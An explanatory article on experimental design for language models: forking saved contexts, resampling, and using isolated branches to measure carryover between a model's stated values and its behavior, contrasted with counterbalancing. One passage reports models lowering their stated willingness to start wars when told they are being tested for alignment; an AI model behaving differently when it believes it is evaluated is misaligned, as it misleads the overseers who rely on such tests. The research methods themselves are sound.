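# Forking and resampling a language model's context to control order effects in experiments

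## What are order effects, and what does it mean to fork a model's context?

An order effect is a change in a measurement's result that depends on where the measurement falls in a sequence. Psychologists face order effects when they give one person two tasks or questions in a row, because the first can change how the person handles the second. Researchers face the same problem when they compare what a large language model states about its values with what it does. With a language model, though, they can fork the context, which means copying the text the model has received so far and continuing each copy differently. They can then run the measurements in both orders, and each one alone, from the same starting point.

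Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it values candor, and the model says it does. The researcher then asks for feedback on a weak business plan, and the model replies that the plan will probably lose money. The model may have been disposed toward candor all along, or the first question may have made it candid when it would otherwise have praised the plan. The transcript is consistent with both explanations. Asking for the feedback first doesn't settle the matter either, because the model's blunt feedback would then be in the context when the researcher asks about its values, and could influence its answer.

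*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures stated beliefs and behaviors separately. A stated belief is the model's response to a question about what it believes, and a behavior is its choice among available actions, made by calling a software tool. In one of the paper's examples, support for veganism is the stated belief and choosing a vegan restaurant is the behavior. The paper defines each as a probability given a context, so a measurement of either applies to the text that came before it and may not hold after different text.

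### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about 3.5 English characters each for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*). The model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and the results of any tools. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate step, sampling, picks one. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a technical note, describes sampling as a function that takes the probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. The program running the model adds that token to the context and repeats the process until the reply ends.

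Suppose a model's reply so far reads "This plan is", and the model assigns a probability of 50 percent to "promising" as the next word, 30 percent to "risky" and 20 percent to "unclear". A random number below 0.5 selects "promising", one between 0.5 and 0.8 selects "risky", and anything higher selects "unclear". If the first run draws 0.62 and the second draws 0.31, the first reply calls the plan risky and the second calls it promising. From that word on, the two replies have different contexts and can end up giving quite different feedback, even though the researcher sent the same request to the same model both times.

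A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the likeliest tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. If the percentages above are for temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "promising" to about 66 percent and a temperature of 2 would lower it to about 42 percent. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, which should make replies repeatable.

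In practice it usually does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how servers group requests from many users into batches. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because the hardware rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one ranks first. Experimenters also can't always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets it to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. A single reply is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible replies, and a claim about how a model behaves in some context is a claim about how often it behaves that way.

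### What a new context resets

A chat program usually resends the conversation to the model with each new message, though the chat window gives the impression of a partner who remembers it. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request. By the tenth turn, the model receives one long text that includes the earlier turns. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are the same as they were at the first turn.

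An ordinary chat model with no memory feature starts each new context with only its weights and whatever instructions the provider or researcher puts there. A question about candor asked yesterday can't affect the feedback the model gives today if that question isn't in today's text. Within one context, the first question can affect later answers because the model computes every later token from input that includes the question and the model's reply to it.

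In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) call a particular set of weights a model, and those weights together with a particular text in the context an instance. Each new context therefore starts a new instance of the same model. They ask whether a belief belongs to the model or to the instance, and the same question applies to values. For example, a model might state that it values candor in nearly every new context, or an instance might state this only after a conversation that led to it.

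The reset has exceptions. Some storage features are harmless if the researcher knows about them. OpenAI can keep a conversation on its servers, and Anthropic is testing threads that let a developer send only the new messages, but in both cases the text still belongs to one conversation. Persistent memory is a bigger problem because it can bring material from one conversation into another, so a researcher who wants a clean reset has to switch it off. Tools can also carry changes between runs. If the model edits a file during one run and nobody restores it, the next run begins with the edited file.

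### Order effects in experiments with people

Thompson Rivers University's *Experimental Design* describes two basic ways to compare conditions in experiments with people. In a between-subjects design, each participant goes through only one condition. In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through all of them, so the researcher can compare the same person across conditions.

*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) gives the example of a study on background music and concentration. Participants solve one set of problems in silence (condition A) and another with music playing (condition B). If everyone works in silence first and then does better with music, the music may have helped, but so may practice with the format. If they do worse, they may simply be tired. Order and condition changed together, so the researcher cannot tell their effects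 apart.

One kind of order effect is carryover, the change in a second measurement caused by taking the first. McGraw Hill's textbook glossary *Key Terms* defines it similarly, as exposure to one condition altering behavior under later ones. For example, if people solve two sets of problems, the effect of practice from the first set on the second is carryover. If the second set always falls late in the afternoon, drowsiness from the hour is also an order effect, but it isn't carryover because the first set did not cause it.

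The standard response is counterbalancing, which means running the conditions in different orders so that order is no longer tied to condition. In the music study, a random half of the participants would do A and then B, and the other half B and then A. As the textbook chapter on the Crump Lab's site notes, the researcher can also analyze the AB and BA groups separately to see whether the order made a difference. However, counterbalancing does not remove the carryover from anyone's second task. The carryover cancels in the average only if A affects B as much as B affects A, an assumption that Ho and Min dispute.

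A between-subjects design avoids carryover because each participant does only one task. It usually takes more participants, though, and the groups consist of different people. A single measurement also still has a context, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind. The same chapter describes an experiment in which Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The first group gave 9 a mean rating of 5.13, higher than the second group gave 221. Presumably people who saw only the 9 compared it with other small numbers.

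Ho and Min define carryover relative to the result that the same person would have given at the second session if they had not attended the first. Nobody can observe that result for a person who attended the first session. With a language model, a researcher can run the corresponding comparison from a saved context.

### Forking, resampling and two kinds of pair

The starting state, S, is the saved context, settings and tool environment from which an experiment's branches begin. Forking means making copies of S, called branches, and continuing each one differently. *Multiversal views on language models* (2021) represented a model's output as a tree in a writing tool that let authors explore alternative continuations of a text.

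*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) gives more exact definitions, borrowed from the version control software that programmers use to keep lines of work separate. A conversation state is an ordered sequence of messages, and a checkpoint is a snapshot of that sequence that cannot be changed. A branch consists of the checkpoint's messages followed by new ones. Two branches from one checkpoint therefore share a history, and adding messages to one does not change the other. Saving the messages may be enough for a programmer who wants to try two designs, but an experimenter also needs the same model, sampling settings and tool environment in each branch, because a difference in any of these could look like an order effect.

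To fork a context, a researcher sends the same saved history in two requests and ends each with a different message. If OpenAI stores the responses, the researcher can instead specify an earlier response to continue from, and can use the same one in several requests.

Resampling means drawing several continuations from the same context to estimate how often each outcome occurs. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They argue that one written chain of reasoning is a poor guide to what caused a decision, because the same prompt could have led to many other chains. In one set of experiments, they cut a chain at each sentence in turn and generated the rest 100 times from the text before the cut.

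Researchers fork a context by varying what the model receives next, and resample by drawing several replies from the same context. Resampled replies differ only because of randomness in sampling, called sampling noise. An experiment on order needs both, because if each branch runs only once and the model criticizes a business plan in one and praises it in the other, sampling noise alone could explain the difference.

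Now let V stand for the value that the model states and B for its behavior on the test. In the example, V is the answer to the question about candor, and B is the feedback on the business plan, which the researcher might score as candid or not. The smallest useful tree looks like this:

```
S --+-- V --- B     one continuous context:
    |               V and B form a same-context pair
    |
    +-- V           separate copies of S:
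    +-- B           this V and this B form a fresh-context pair
```

A same-context pair is a statement and a behavior from one continuous context. In the top branch, the question about candor and the model's answer are already in the context when the model gives its feedback. A fresh-context pair is a statement and a behavior from separate copies of S, so neither appears in the other's context. If the two agree, it cannot be because the model matched its feedback to its answer. A fuller experiment also includes branches in which the behavior comes first, and it resamples every branch many times.

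What counts as a fresh context depends on where S ends. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about a case, such as how likely it is that a certain player in a game is hiding a role, and sampled several pieces of reasoning for each case. After each piece, they separately prompted the model for a probability and for a decision. They then compared probabilities and decisions that followed the same reasoning with ones that followed different reasoning about the same case. Even answers that followed the same reasoning are fresh-context pairs in the sense used here, because the reasoning is part of S and neither answer appears in the other's context. If the researchers had saved the context before the reasoning began, the two answers would have shared less text, and any agreement between them would have had to come from the case description and the weights.

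## How does an experiment with elicitation-first, behavior-first and isolated branches work?

The experiment runs four sets of branches from one starting state, S. Two of the sets are isolated branches. In one, the model answers only the question about its value (V), and in the other it takes only the behavioral test (B). In the elicitation-first branches, the model answers the value question and then takes the test in the same context. In the behavior-first branches, it does both in the opposite order. The researcher repeats each set many times, then compares how often the model endorses the value and how often it acts accordingly.

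### Preparing the starting state and the two measurements

The researcher begins by fixing S. In the example about candor, S might contain only a short system prompt (standing instructions at the top of the context) telling the model that it is a general assistant. S can also be a conversation already under way. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used starting states of this kind, taken from conversations about mental health. For each conversation, the auditors kept the preceding turns, the instructions to the chatbot and the auditing model, and the choice of models the same while generating an original and an altered branch. They calculated the difference between the two branches within each conversation before averaging, which removed the differences between conversations. A researcher who studies order effects from many starting states can do the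 same.

The value question and the behavioral test come next. Both should concern the same behavior, because otherwise a gap between them may only reflect a difference in topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used the same scenario for both. In one task, the model chose whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. In a separate task, it wrote the advice.

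A model's questionnaire answers match its behavior much better when the questions are about the specific task. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire, followed by a behavioral task in the same conversation. One kind asked about the task itself, for example whether the model intended to be careful when turning over cards in a card game. Answers to these questions correlated with behavior at 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion) and 0.67 for honesty, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The other kind asked about broad personality traits, and no trait had a correlation above 0.07 with behavior on those tasks.

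A specific question such as "Would you tell a user that their business plan is weak?" matches the test better than "Do you value candor?", but in an elicitation-first branch it nearly reveals the test to the model. At a minimum, the prompt for each measurement should not mention the other measurement or ask the model to be consistent. Kocielnik and colleagues followed this rule. The value question should also be worded the same in behavior-first and isolated branches, because "Given the feedback you just wrote, do you value candor?" is a different question from "Do you value candor?"

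One wording may also produce an unusual answer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asked models for their stated principle using an original prompt and several paraphrases, and reports a case where a GPT model chose the same principle in 10 of 11 wordings. A researcher who uses several wordings needs to use the same mix in every set of branches.

The scoring rules also need to cover noncommittal replies. *Alignment Revisited* discarded neutral answers to its forced choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "equal" or "depends" to dilemmas, excluded those answers when it ranked the models' preferences, and separately reported how often they occurred. The separate report matters in an experiment on order because dropping noncommittal replies can make the first measurement seem to have increased candor when it only made some replies more evasive. Suppose 120 of 200 replies are candid, a rate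 of 60%, without the first measurement. If the first measurement makes 40 of the other 80 noncommittal and the researcher drops them, the same 120 candid replies make up 75% of the remainder.

### Running and scoring the branches

The running example is invented. It uses 200 runs in each of the four sets, for 800 runs in total. Half of the runs contain both measurements, so there are 1,200 replies to score.

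The isolated value question is the easiest set to add to an existing conversation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked models to rate their own states from 0 to 9 after every turn of ten-turn conversations. They put each question on a side branch, then dropped the question and answer so that the main conversation continued without them. This gave them ratings at ten points in each conversation, and the model gave each one with no other rating in its context.

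In the elicitation-first branches, each run samples a new answer to the value question and then samples the feedback, so in the example about one run in ten includes an answer that does not endorse candor. The feedback in these branches shows the effect of asking the question, averaged over the answers the model gave.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured a different quantity, the effect of having given a particular answer, in 22 models. It placed either "Yes" or "No" in the model's earlier turn as the answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then recorded the model's answer to another question about the same thing, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" The difference between the two conditions is the effect of "Yes" compared with "No". To find out whether "Yes" raised the second answer or "No" lowered it, a researcher also needs a branch in which nobody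 asked the first question.

For yes-or-no questions, a researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the average without sampling. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, did this for pairs of survey questions in both orders. Kang recorded the probability of each answer to the first question, put each answer into the conversation in turn, and recorded the probabilities for the second question after each. Kang then weighted the results by the probability of the first answer, so if "yes" had a probability of 90%, the branch containing "yes" counted for 90% of the total. Feedback on a business plan has too many possible replies to list, so the researcher has to sample replies and score them.

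Whoever scores the feedback should not know which branch it came from. The researcher cuts each piece of feedback out of its transcript, shuffles it with the rest and gives the scorer only the plan, the feedback and the criteria. A scorer who had just read the model's praise of candor might score the feedback more harshly or more leniently. A reply that begins "Since I value candor" still reveals its branch, so the researcher can flag such replies and have them scored again without that sentence to see whether the result changes.

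With 1,200 replies, the scorer will often be another model. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment that used a model to grade participants' work, found that grades on one task rose with word count (a rank correlation of 0.65). If the question about candor made the feedback longer, a grader like this could score it as more candid even if the judgments in it were no franker. Comparing word counts across the branches would reveal this problem, and human scores for a sample of the replies might too. In the same experiment, the model's rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.79 on one task but only 0.58 on another.

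Language models used as scorers have order effects too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) presented two business models to three language models, then swapped the order of the business models. All three language models gave somewhat different results after the swap. Scoring each reply in a new context is safer, because earlier replies in a long shared context may affect the scores for later ones.

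### What the comparisons estimate

Score a statement 1 if it endorses candor and 0 if it does not, and score feedback 1 if it is candid and 0 if it is not. E[B | S] then stands for the average behavior score over all the replies that the model could give from S, which is the same as the share of candid replies. E[B | S, V first] is the share when the value question and its answer come before the test. The two carryover effects are:

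```
carryover onto behavior   = E[B | S, V first] - E[B | S]
carryover onto statements = E[V | S, B first] - E[V | S]
```

In each line, the isolated branches supply the baseline that Ho and Min could define for people but not observe.

The invented results are as follows.

| Set of branches | Statements endorsing candor | Candid feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Value question alone | 180 of 200 (90%) | |
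| Feedback alone | | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Value question, then feedback | 180 of 200 (90%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Feedback, then value question | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Carryover onto behavior is 78 minus 60, or +18 percentage points, so asking about candor made candid feedback more common. Carryover onto statements is 80 minus 90, or -10 points, so the model endorsed candor less often once it had given feedback. In a real experiment, the researcher would also have to check that these differences are larger than sampling noise.

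The table contains some repetition, which helps the researcher catch mistakes. When the model answers the value question at the start of an elicitation-first branch, its context is the same as in an isolated branch, so the share of endorsements should be the same apart from sampling noise. The same applies to feedback at the start of a behavior-first branch. If the model endorsed candor in 90% of the isolated statements but only 75% of the opening statements in elicitation-first branches, the researcher should look for a mistake, such as instructions that mention a second task in one set and not in the other.

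The researcher can also measure the gap between statements and behavior, which is the share of statements that endorse candor minus the share of feedback that is candid. The gap is 30 points in the isolated branches (90 minus 60), 12 points in the elicitation-first branches (90 minus 78), and 20 points in the behavior-first branches (80 minus 60).

These three gaps and the two carryover effects are tied together by simple arithmetic:

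```
elicitation-first gap = isolated gap - carryover onto behavior     (12 = 30 - 18)
behavior-first gap    = isolated gap + carryover onto statements   (20 = 30 + (-10))
```

A researcher who ran only the elicitation-first branches would find a gap of 12 points and might conclude that the model's behavior nearly matches what it states. A model with an isolated gap of 12 points and no carryover could produce the same result. Only the isolated test of behavior can distinguish that model from one whose gap was affected by carryover.

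Many designs leave out one of the four sets. Kocielnik and colleagues ran the questionnaire and the task both in one conversation and in separate ones, while varying the type of questionnaire and the way they induced an identity in the model. The correlation between stated intention and behavior fell from 0.47 in a shared conversation to -0.07 in separate ones for sycophancy, and from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. This comparison shows how much of the match depends on having the answers in the context. It does not show whether doing the task first would have changed the answers, because the questionnaire always came first in the shared conversation.

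### Controls for the first measurement

The 18 points of carryover onto behavior come from comparing branches that differ in several ways. Before the model gives feedback in an elicitation-first branch, it has a longer context, has already completed one exchange, has answered a question, and has described one of its own values. Any of these differences could have contributed to the carryover. To find out which did, the researcher adds sets of branches that replace the question about candor with something else.

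| What comes before the business plan | Example | What it rules out if feedback stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Filler turn of similar length | A short passage about papermaking, which the model acknowledges | Any extra text or extra turn makes the feedback more candid |
| Unrelated question | "Which is longer, a mile or a kilometer?" | Answering any question makes the feedback more candid |
| Question about a different value | "Do you value tidiness?" | Any question about the model's values makes the feedback more candid |

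Suppose instead that 78% of the feedback were candid after the question about tidiness. The researcher could no longer attribute the change to the topic of candor. Perhaps a question about values makes the model treat what follows as a test of its character. Controls help explain carryover but don't remove it, so carryover would still be 18 points, and a test given after the value question would still overstate how candid the model is without that question.

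Kindness, for example, would be a poor choice of value for the control question, because a model that has just endorsed kindness may soften its feedback. If the feedback fell to 50% candid after that question, subtracting the control would make the effect of asking about candor look like 28 points, but 10 of those points would come from the control question making the feedback less candid.

A control can also serve as the baseline, which changes what the experiment estimates. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had models choose on behalf of a character, for instance how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Before the choice, the model read about something good, neutral or bad that the character had done earlier. The paper measures the effects of good and bad histories against the neutral one, so its results exclude any effect that all histories share. The equivalent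 in the running example would be to subtract the feedback after the tidiness question from the feedback after the candor question. Both baselines are legitimate, but the isolated baseline gives the total effect of measuring the value first, while the control baseline gives only the part specific to candor.

Martorell and Bianchi used several controls at once. They compared the model's internal state after a rating question with its state after the real next message in the conversation. They also asked an unrelated question about the length of the previous reply and a question about how the user seemed to feel. The unrelated question changed the internal state about as much as the question about feelings, so an experimenter shouldn't assume that an unrelated question is harmless.

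The behavior-first branches need controls too. A one-line filler question would be too short, because the context already holds a business plan and perhaps several hundred words of feedback when the researcher asks about candor. A news article and the model's summary of it could provide filler of similar length. Feedback on a strong plan would be a closer match, because it involves the same kind of task without the pressure to flatter.

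### Reading the pattern of results

If both carryover effects are close to zero, the gap is nearly the same in all three arrangements, and order has little effect on these averages. Kang found such small effects for some pairs of survey questions put to a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. For one pair, moving a question from first to second place changed the share of "yes" answers by less than one percentage point in either direction.

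A result near zero can mislead in two ways. If 98% of the feedback in the isolated branches is candid, the value question can raise that rate by at most two percentage points. The average can also hide changes that cancel out, for example if the question makes feedback more candid in runs where the model endorses candor and less candid in runs where it does not.

Carryover can also affect only one of the two questions. In another of Kang's pairs, the answers to one question hardly depended on its position, but the other question's share of "yes" fell by 73 points when it came second. If asking about candor changes the feedback but giving feedback does not change the statements about candor, the researcher can put the feedback test first and get both measurements at their isolated rates from one context. Running all four sets of branches once would justify using a single order afterwards,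 at least from the same S.

Kang's figures warrant caution because, for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer with near certainty in most measurements. When answers are this lopsided, a small change in the prompt can flip the result completely. Kang labeled the answer options A and B, then swapped the labels. The 73-point drop is the average of a drop of about 96 points with one labeling and 50 with the other.

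In the running example, the gap between the two measurements shrinks in both orders. Statements fall from 90% to 80% when they follow feedback, and candid feedback rises from 60% to 78% when it follows the value question. One explanation is that the model tends to produce text that agrees with what it has already written.

Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll that shows the same pattern in people. Half of the respondents rated Bill Clinton's honesty and then Al Gore's, and the other half rated Gore first. In the group asked about Clinton first, 50% called Clinton honest and 60% called Gore honest. In the group asked about Gore first, 68% called Gore honest and 57% called Clinton honest. Gore's lead was 18 points when comparing only each group's first answer, but 10 points within the Clinton-first group and 11 within the Gore-first group.

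Models differ in how seeing their own predictions affects whether they act consistently with them. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked models how traits such as age would affect how much money a character sends to another player in a trust game. The models then played the characters, with or without their own predictions in the prompt. Seeing the predictions raised the rank correlation between prediction and play from 0.50 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 27B, the correlation fell from 0.40 to almost zero. The researchers supplied the predictions as part of the instructions, so the effect may differ from that of an answer the model gave earlier in a conversation.

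A statement can also make the opposite behavior more likely. If only 45% of feedback were candid after the value question, carryover would be -15 points and the gap would widen from 30 to 45 points. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people licensing: they sometimes behave more selfishly after a good deed. The reverse, behaving better after doing something wrong, is called compensation. La Cava and Tagarelli looked for both in eight open models. Good histories mostly made the moral choice more likely, which fits consistency rather than licensing. One model, Ministral 8B, showed compensation, choosing the moral option more often after a bad history than after a neutral one. These histories belonged to a character, so the results are weaker evidence about how a model responds to its own earlier statements.

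Kocielnik and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-reports with its behavior. Pooled over the tasks, the correlation was -0.53 when both were in the same conversation and +0.10 when they were in separate ones. The model tended to act against its own answers when they were in view. This doesn't establish that carryover onto behavior was negative, because a correlation doesn't measure a shift in the average. But it is what one might expect if stating an intention pushed the model the other way.

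### Why the isolated branch is only a baseline

The isolated branch measures how often a model produces a certain reply from S when no other measurement has come first. Both S and the measurement itself can affect that rate. The isolated results therefore don't establish that the model values candor 90% of the time and practices it 60% of the time in general, or that any other result is a distortion.

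*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives an idea of how much S can matter. Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in various scenarios, with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The sentence lowered average willingness by 13.43 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and lowered it in all 20 models. A researcher could include that sentence in S or leave it out. The branch would be isolated either way, since no measurement precedes the test, but the two baselines would differ by about 13 points.

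The carryover effects also depend on S. In one of Armstrong's models, changing only the system prompt reversed the direction in which an important internal component responded to the model's earlier answer.

The value question is also part of the context for the model's answer. Martorell and Bianchi trained probes to estimate a model's state from its internal activity, and compared these estimates with the model's ratings of itself. The ratings matched estimates taken after the question much better than those taken before it. Eliciting a statement in an isolated branch therefore removes the influence of earlier questions, but the value question itself can still affect the statement.

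A stable statement also may not describe the particular model that makes it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about their own behavior with their statements about "capable AI agents in general". When the questions included enough detail to be informative, the general statements predicted a model's behavior as well as its statements about itself. Other models' answers about themselves were better predictors, correlating with the model's behavior at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for its own answers. If 90% of isolated statements endorse candor, the model may be repeating what AI assistants usually say about candor.

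A real conversation may not resemble the isolated branch. If a company's users often discuss honesty with the model before they show it their plans, the 78% from the elicitation-first branches may predict the feedback they receive better than the 60%. To measure that feedback properly, the researcher would put a typical conversation of that kind into S and run the four sets of branches from there.

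## Why is it not enough to alternate the order and average?

A researcher who wants a single figure for the gap between statements and behavior could run half the conversations in each order and average the results, as psychologists do with people. In the running example, the gap is 12 points when the value question comes first and 20 points when the feedback comes first, so the average is 16. The gap between the isolated measurements is 30 points, so averaging understates it by almost half. More runs would only make the estimate of 16 more precise.

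### When carryover cancels

The gap in each order differs from the isolated gap by one carryover effect, so the average works out as follows:

```
average gap = isolated gap - (carryover onto behavior - carryover onto statements) / 2
         16 = 30 - (18 - (-10)) / 2
```

The average equals the isolated gap only if the two carryover effects have the same size and direction. Suppose each measurement lowered the result of the other by 10 points. When measured second, statements endorsing candor would fall from 90% to 80%, and candid feedback from 60% to 50%. The gap would be 40 points in one order and 20 in the other, which average to the correct 30.

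In the running example, though, both carryover effects narrow the gap, so they add up when the researcher averages the two orders. The same would happen with any model that tends to agree with what it has already written. Counterbalancing therefore doesn't protect against the carryover that a researcher comparing words with deeds has most reason to expect.

Whether carryover cancels also depends on the quantity being estimated. If carryover raised the behavior rate by 10 points when behavior was measured second, and lowered the statement rate by 10 points when statements were measured second, the average gap would be 20 points instead of 30. But the overall rate across both measures would still be 75%, as in the isolated branches.

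There is little reason to expect equal carryover in language models. Armstrong identified a direction in each model's internal activity that records whether it has answered "Yes" or "No", then pushed the activity a fixed distance along it. In the instruction-tuned versions of three models, the push moved the next answer the opposite way for 14% to 49% of questions. If the effect's direction can vary between questions within one model, two measurements as different as a value question and a business plan are unlikely to affect each other equally.

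In the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore, Gore's lead was 18 points in first answers but only 3 points in second answers, as Kang notes. Averaging the two gives 10.5 points, which understates the difference in how people rated each man before the other was mentioned.

### The result that a counterbalanced experiment never observes

Ho and Min analyze the problem using potential outcomes, which are the results a person would give under each possible sequence of conditions. The researcher sees the results for only one sequence. In the running example, the two conditions would be the value question and the feedback test, the outcome would be the 0-or-1 score, and the effect of condition would be the gap.

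They prove that the usual pooled estimate, from a regression on all the data, is a weighted average of the effect in the first period and the effect in the second. In the example, the first-period gap is 90 minus 60, or 30 points. The second-period gap compares statements made after feedback with feedback given after statements, and is 80 minus 78, or 2 points. With equal numbers of runs in each order, each gap gets a weight of one half:

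```
pooled gap = 1/2 x 30 + 1/2 x 2 = 16
```

The first-period gap is free of carryover, so the problem lies in the second-period gap. To work out what that gap would have been without carryover, the researcher would need the outcome "without prior exposure", the baseline from which Ho and Min measure carryover. A counterbalanced experiment never observes this baseline, because everyone at the second session has already been through the first.

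The researcher therefore has to make assumptions. Ho and Min show that the second-period effect equals the true effect if three assumptions hold. Carryover must be the same on average in both directions. The people who receive each condition in the second period must not differ in other ways that affect the outcome. And any change over time must affect both conditions equally.

Ho and Min illustrate unequal carryover with an invented opioid, Moxycontin. Participants who take a placebo first carry nothing over to the drug period, but those who take the drug first go through painful withdrawal during their placebo period. In the example, regulators conclude that the drug increases pain. But by Ho and Min's own definitions, the bias runs the other way, because withdrawal makes the placebo period worse and the pooled estimate therefore exaggerates the relief that the drug provides.

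With a language model, the isolated branches supply the missing outcome. A new copy of S is not tired or practiced from the other branches, so experimenters don't need to allow for change over time as long as the model and settings stay the same. They can then estimate the carryover effects of +18 and -10 points from data instead of assuming that the effects are equal.

A researcher who has run both orders from the same S and published only the 16 could recover the 30 from the first measurement in each conversation, without any new runs. This requires that a result not depend on conditions that come later, an assumption that *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2025) calls no anticipation. People can violate it by guessing what is coming, but a model's first answer satisfies it as long as nothing in the context reveals the second measurement.

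Jiang and Ding also prove that, when some people do A then B and others do B then A, the difference between first-period results is the only unbiased estimate of the first-period effect in the class they consider, and that no unbiased estimate of carryover exists. A change in the second period could come from carryover or from the passage of time, and researchers can't tell which from the data. Forking avoids this problem because every branch starts from the same saved state.

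### Remedies designed for people

Ho and Min suggest comparing the effects in the two periods and treating a difference as a warning sign. A drop from 30 points to 2 would certainly be one. But in a small sample the two effects may differ by chance, and they may also match because separate biases offset each other. The researcher can also analyze only the first session, which discards half the data. That is a serious loss in a study of people who are hard to recruit, such as venture capitalists, but a minor one with a model, which the researcher can run another 200 times.

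A washout period, a gap long enough for the first condition to wear off, addresses carryover directly but may leave indirect effects. In another of Ho and Min's examples, people who take Ozempic become more active and stay more active after they stop taking it, and this activity continues to affect their blood sugar. The researcher could measure activity and adjust for it. In Ho and Min's simulations, this kind of adjustment recovered the true effect in a counterbalanced design only when the analysis included the variable that the first condition had changed.

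Ho and Min prefer sequential randomization, in which the researcher randomly assigns conditions again in the second session, so some people receive the same condition twice. In the same simulations, this gave unbiased estimates whether or not the analysis adjusted for the right variable. But it doesn't remove direct carryover, and they still advise against sequential designs for estimating average effects unless practical constraints require one.

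Jiang and Ding show that carryover can be estimated with all four sequences (AA, AB, BA and BB). They define carryover as the difference between the effects of two histories, such as an earlier value question and an earlier round of feedback. A researcher could run the same design on a model by asking the value question twice in some branches and requesting feedback twice in others. An isolated branch lets the researcher compare one history with none, so the four-sequence design would add information about carryover without replacing the isolated baseline.

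### How averaging over option order can hide a bias

Researchers often counterbalance the order of the options within a multiple-choice question, as well as the order of two measurements. If a model tends to pick option B, they list each answer as option B in half the runs. The average can hide what the model is doing here too.

Suppose the researcher replaced the open question about candor with a forced choice between candor and kindness, and ran it 100 times with each labeling. Two very different models would get the same score:

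| Model | Chooses candor when it is option A | Chooses candor when it is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "B" | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Evenly divided between the values | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call the behavior in the top row position lock. They gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas and drew 40 answers per dilemma, 20 with each labeling. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times under each labeling, so its average was exactly 50%, the same as a perfectly neutral model's. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same value 93% of the time.

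Opus's overall index was 0.34, which looks like weak commitment. But it gave the same majority letter under both labelings on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and on the other seven its index was 0.62. Won and colleagues calculate that an indifferent model would produce about six such matches by chance. Opus's 11 is clearly above that, but they treat Claude Sonnet 5's nine as undetermined.

The lock also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. The 11 locked dilemmas came from Anthropic's subscription command-line client. Through the programming interface, the number fell to seven, close to the chance level, and the index rose to 0.66. With reasoning enabled at maximum effort, four dilemmas were locked and the index was 0.64. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 18 locked dilemmas and an index of 0.06 to four and 0.63 when the researchers switched to its programming interface and allowed it to reason.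 Won and colleagues conclude only that the low scores measured the choice of letter, so they can't be evidence of neutrality. They don't claim that the answers given with reasoning reveal the models' true values.

Position lock could also look like carryover. A model might always answer "B" to the forced choice in isolated branches, but choose based on the options' content after it has written feedback, and then pick candor 80% of the time. Its average rate of choosing candor would rise from 50% to 80%, as though giving feedback had strengthened its commitment to candor, even though the isolated branches hadn't measured any preference. To catch this, the researcher needs to use both labelings in every set of branches and look at the results for each labeling separately.

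### When counterbalancing is useful

Counterbalancing works well against a bias that adds the same amount in every arrangement. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, studied which of two conflicting documents Google's Gemma 4-e4b follows. For example, an official guideline might recommend "Agile" while a more recent team update recommends "Waterfall". The model may simply favor the word "Waterfall". Swapping the order of the documents doesn't help, because "Waterfall" is in the recent update both times, so a preference for the word looks like a preference for recent information.

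Fitch therefore also swapped the words between the documents, making four versions of each test. The preference for a word then favors the recent document in two versions and the earlier document in the other two, so it cancels. In a pilot without this counterbalancing, word preference produced an artificial swing of 1.58 nats (a unit of log-odds), which multiplies the odds of an answer by almost five. This swing was about three times the difference between reading a document first and reading it last, which was 0.53 nats. Fitch compares the swing with a position effect of 0.265 nats, which is half of that difference. The pilot did not meet Fitch's own standard for publication, so its numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

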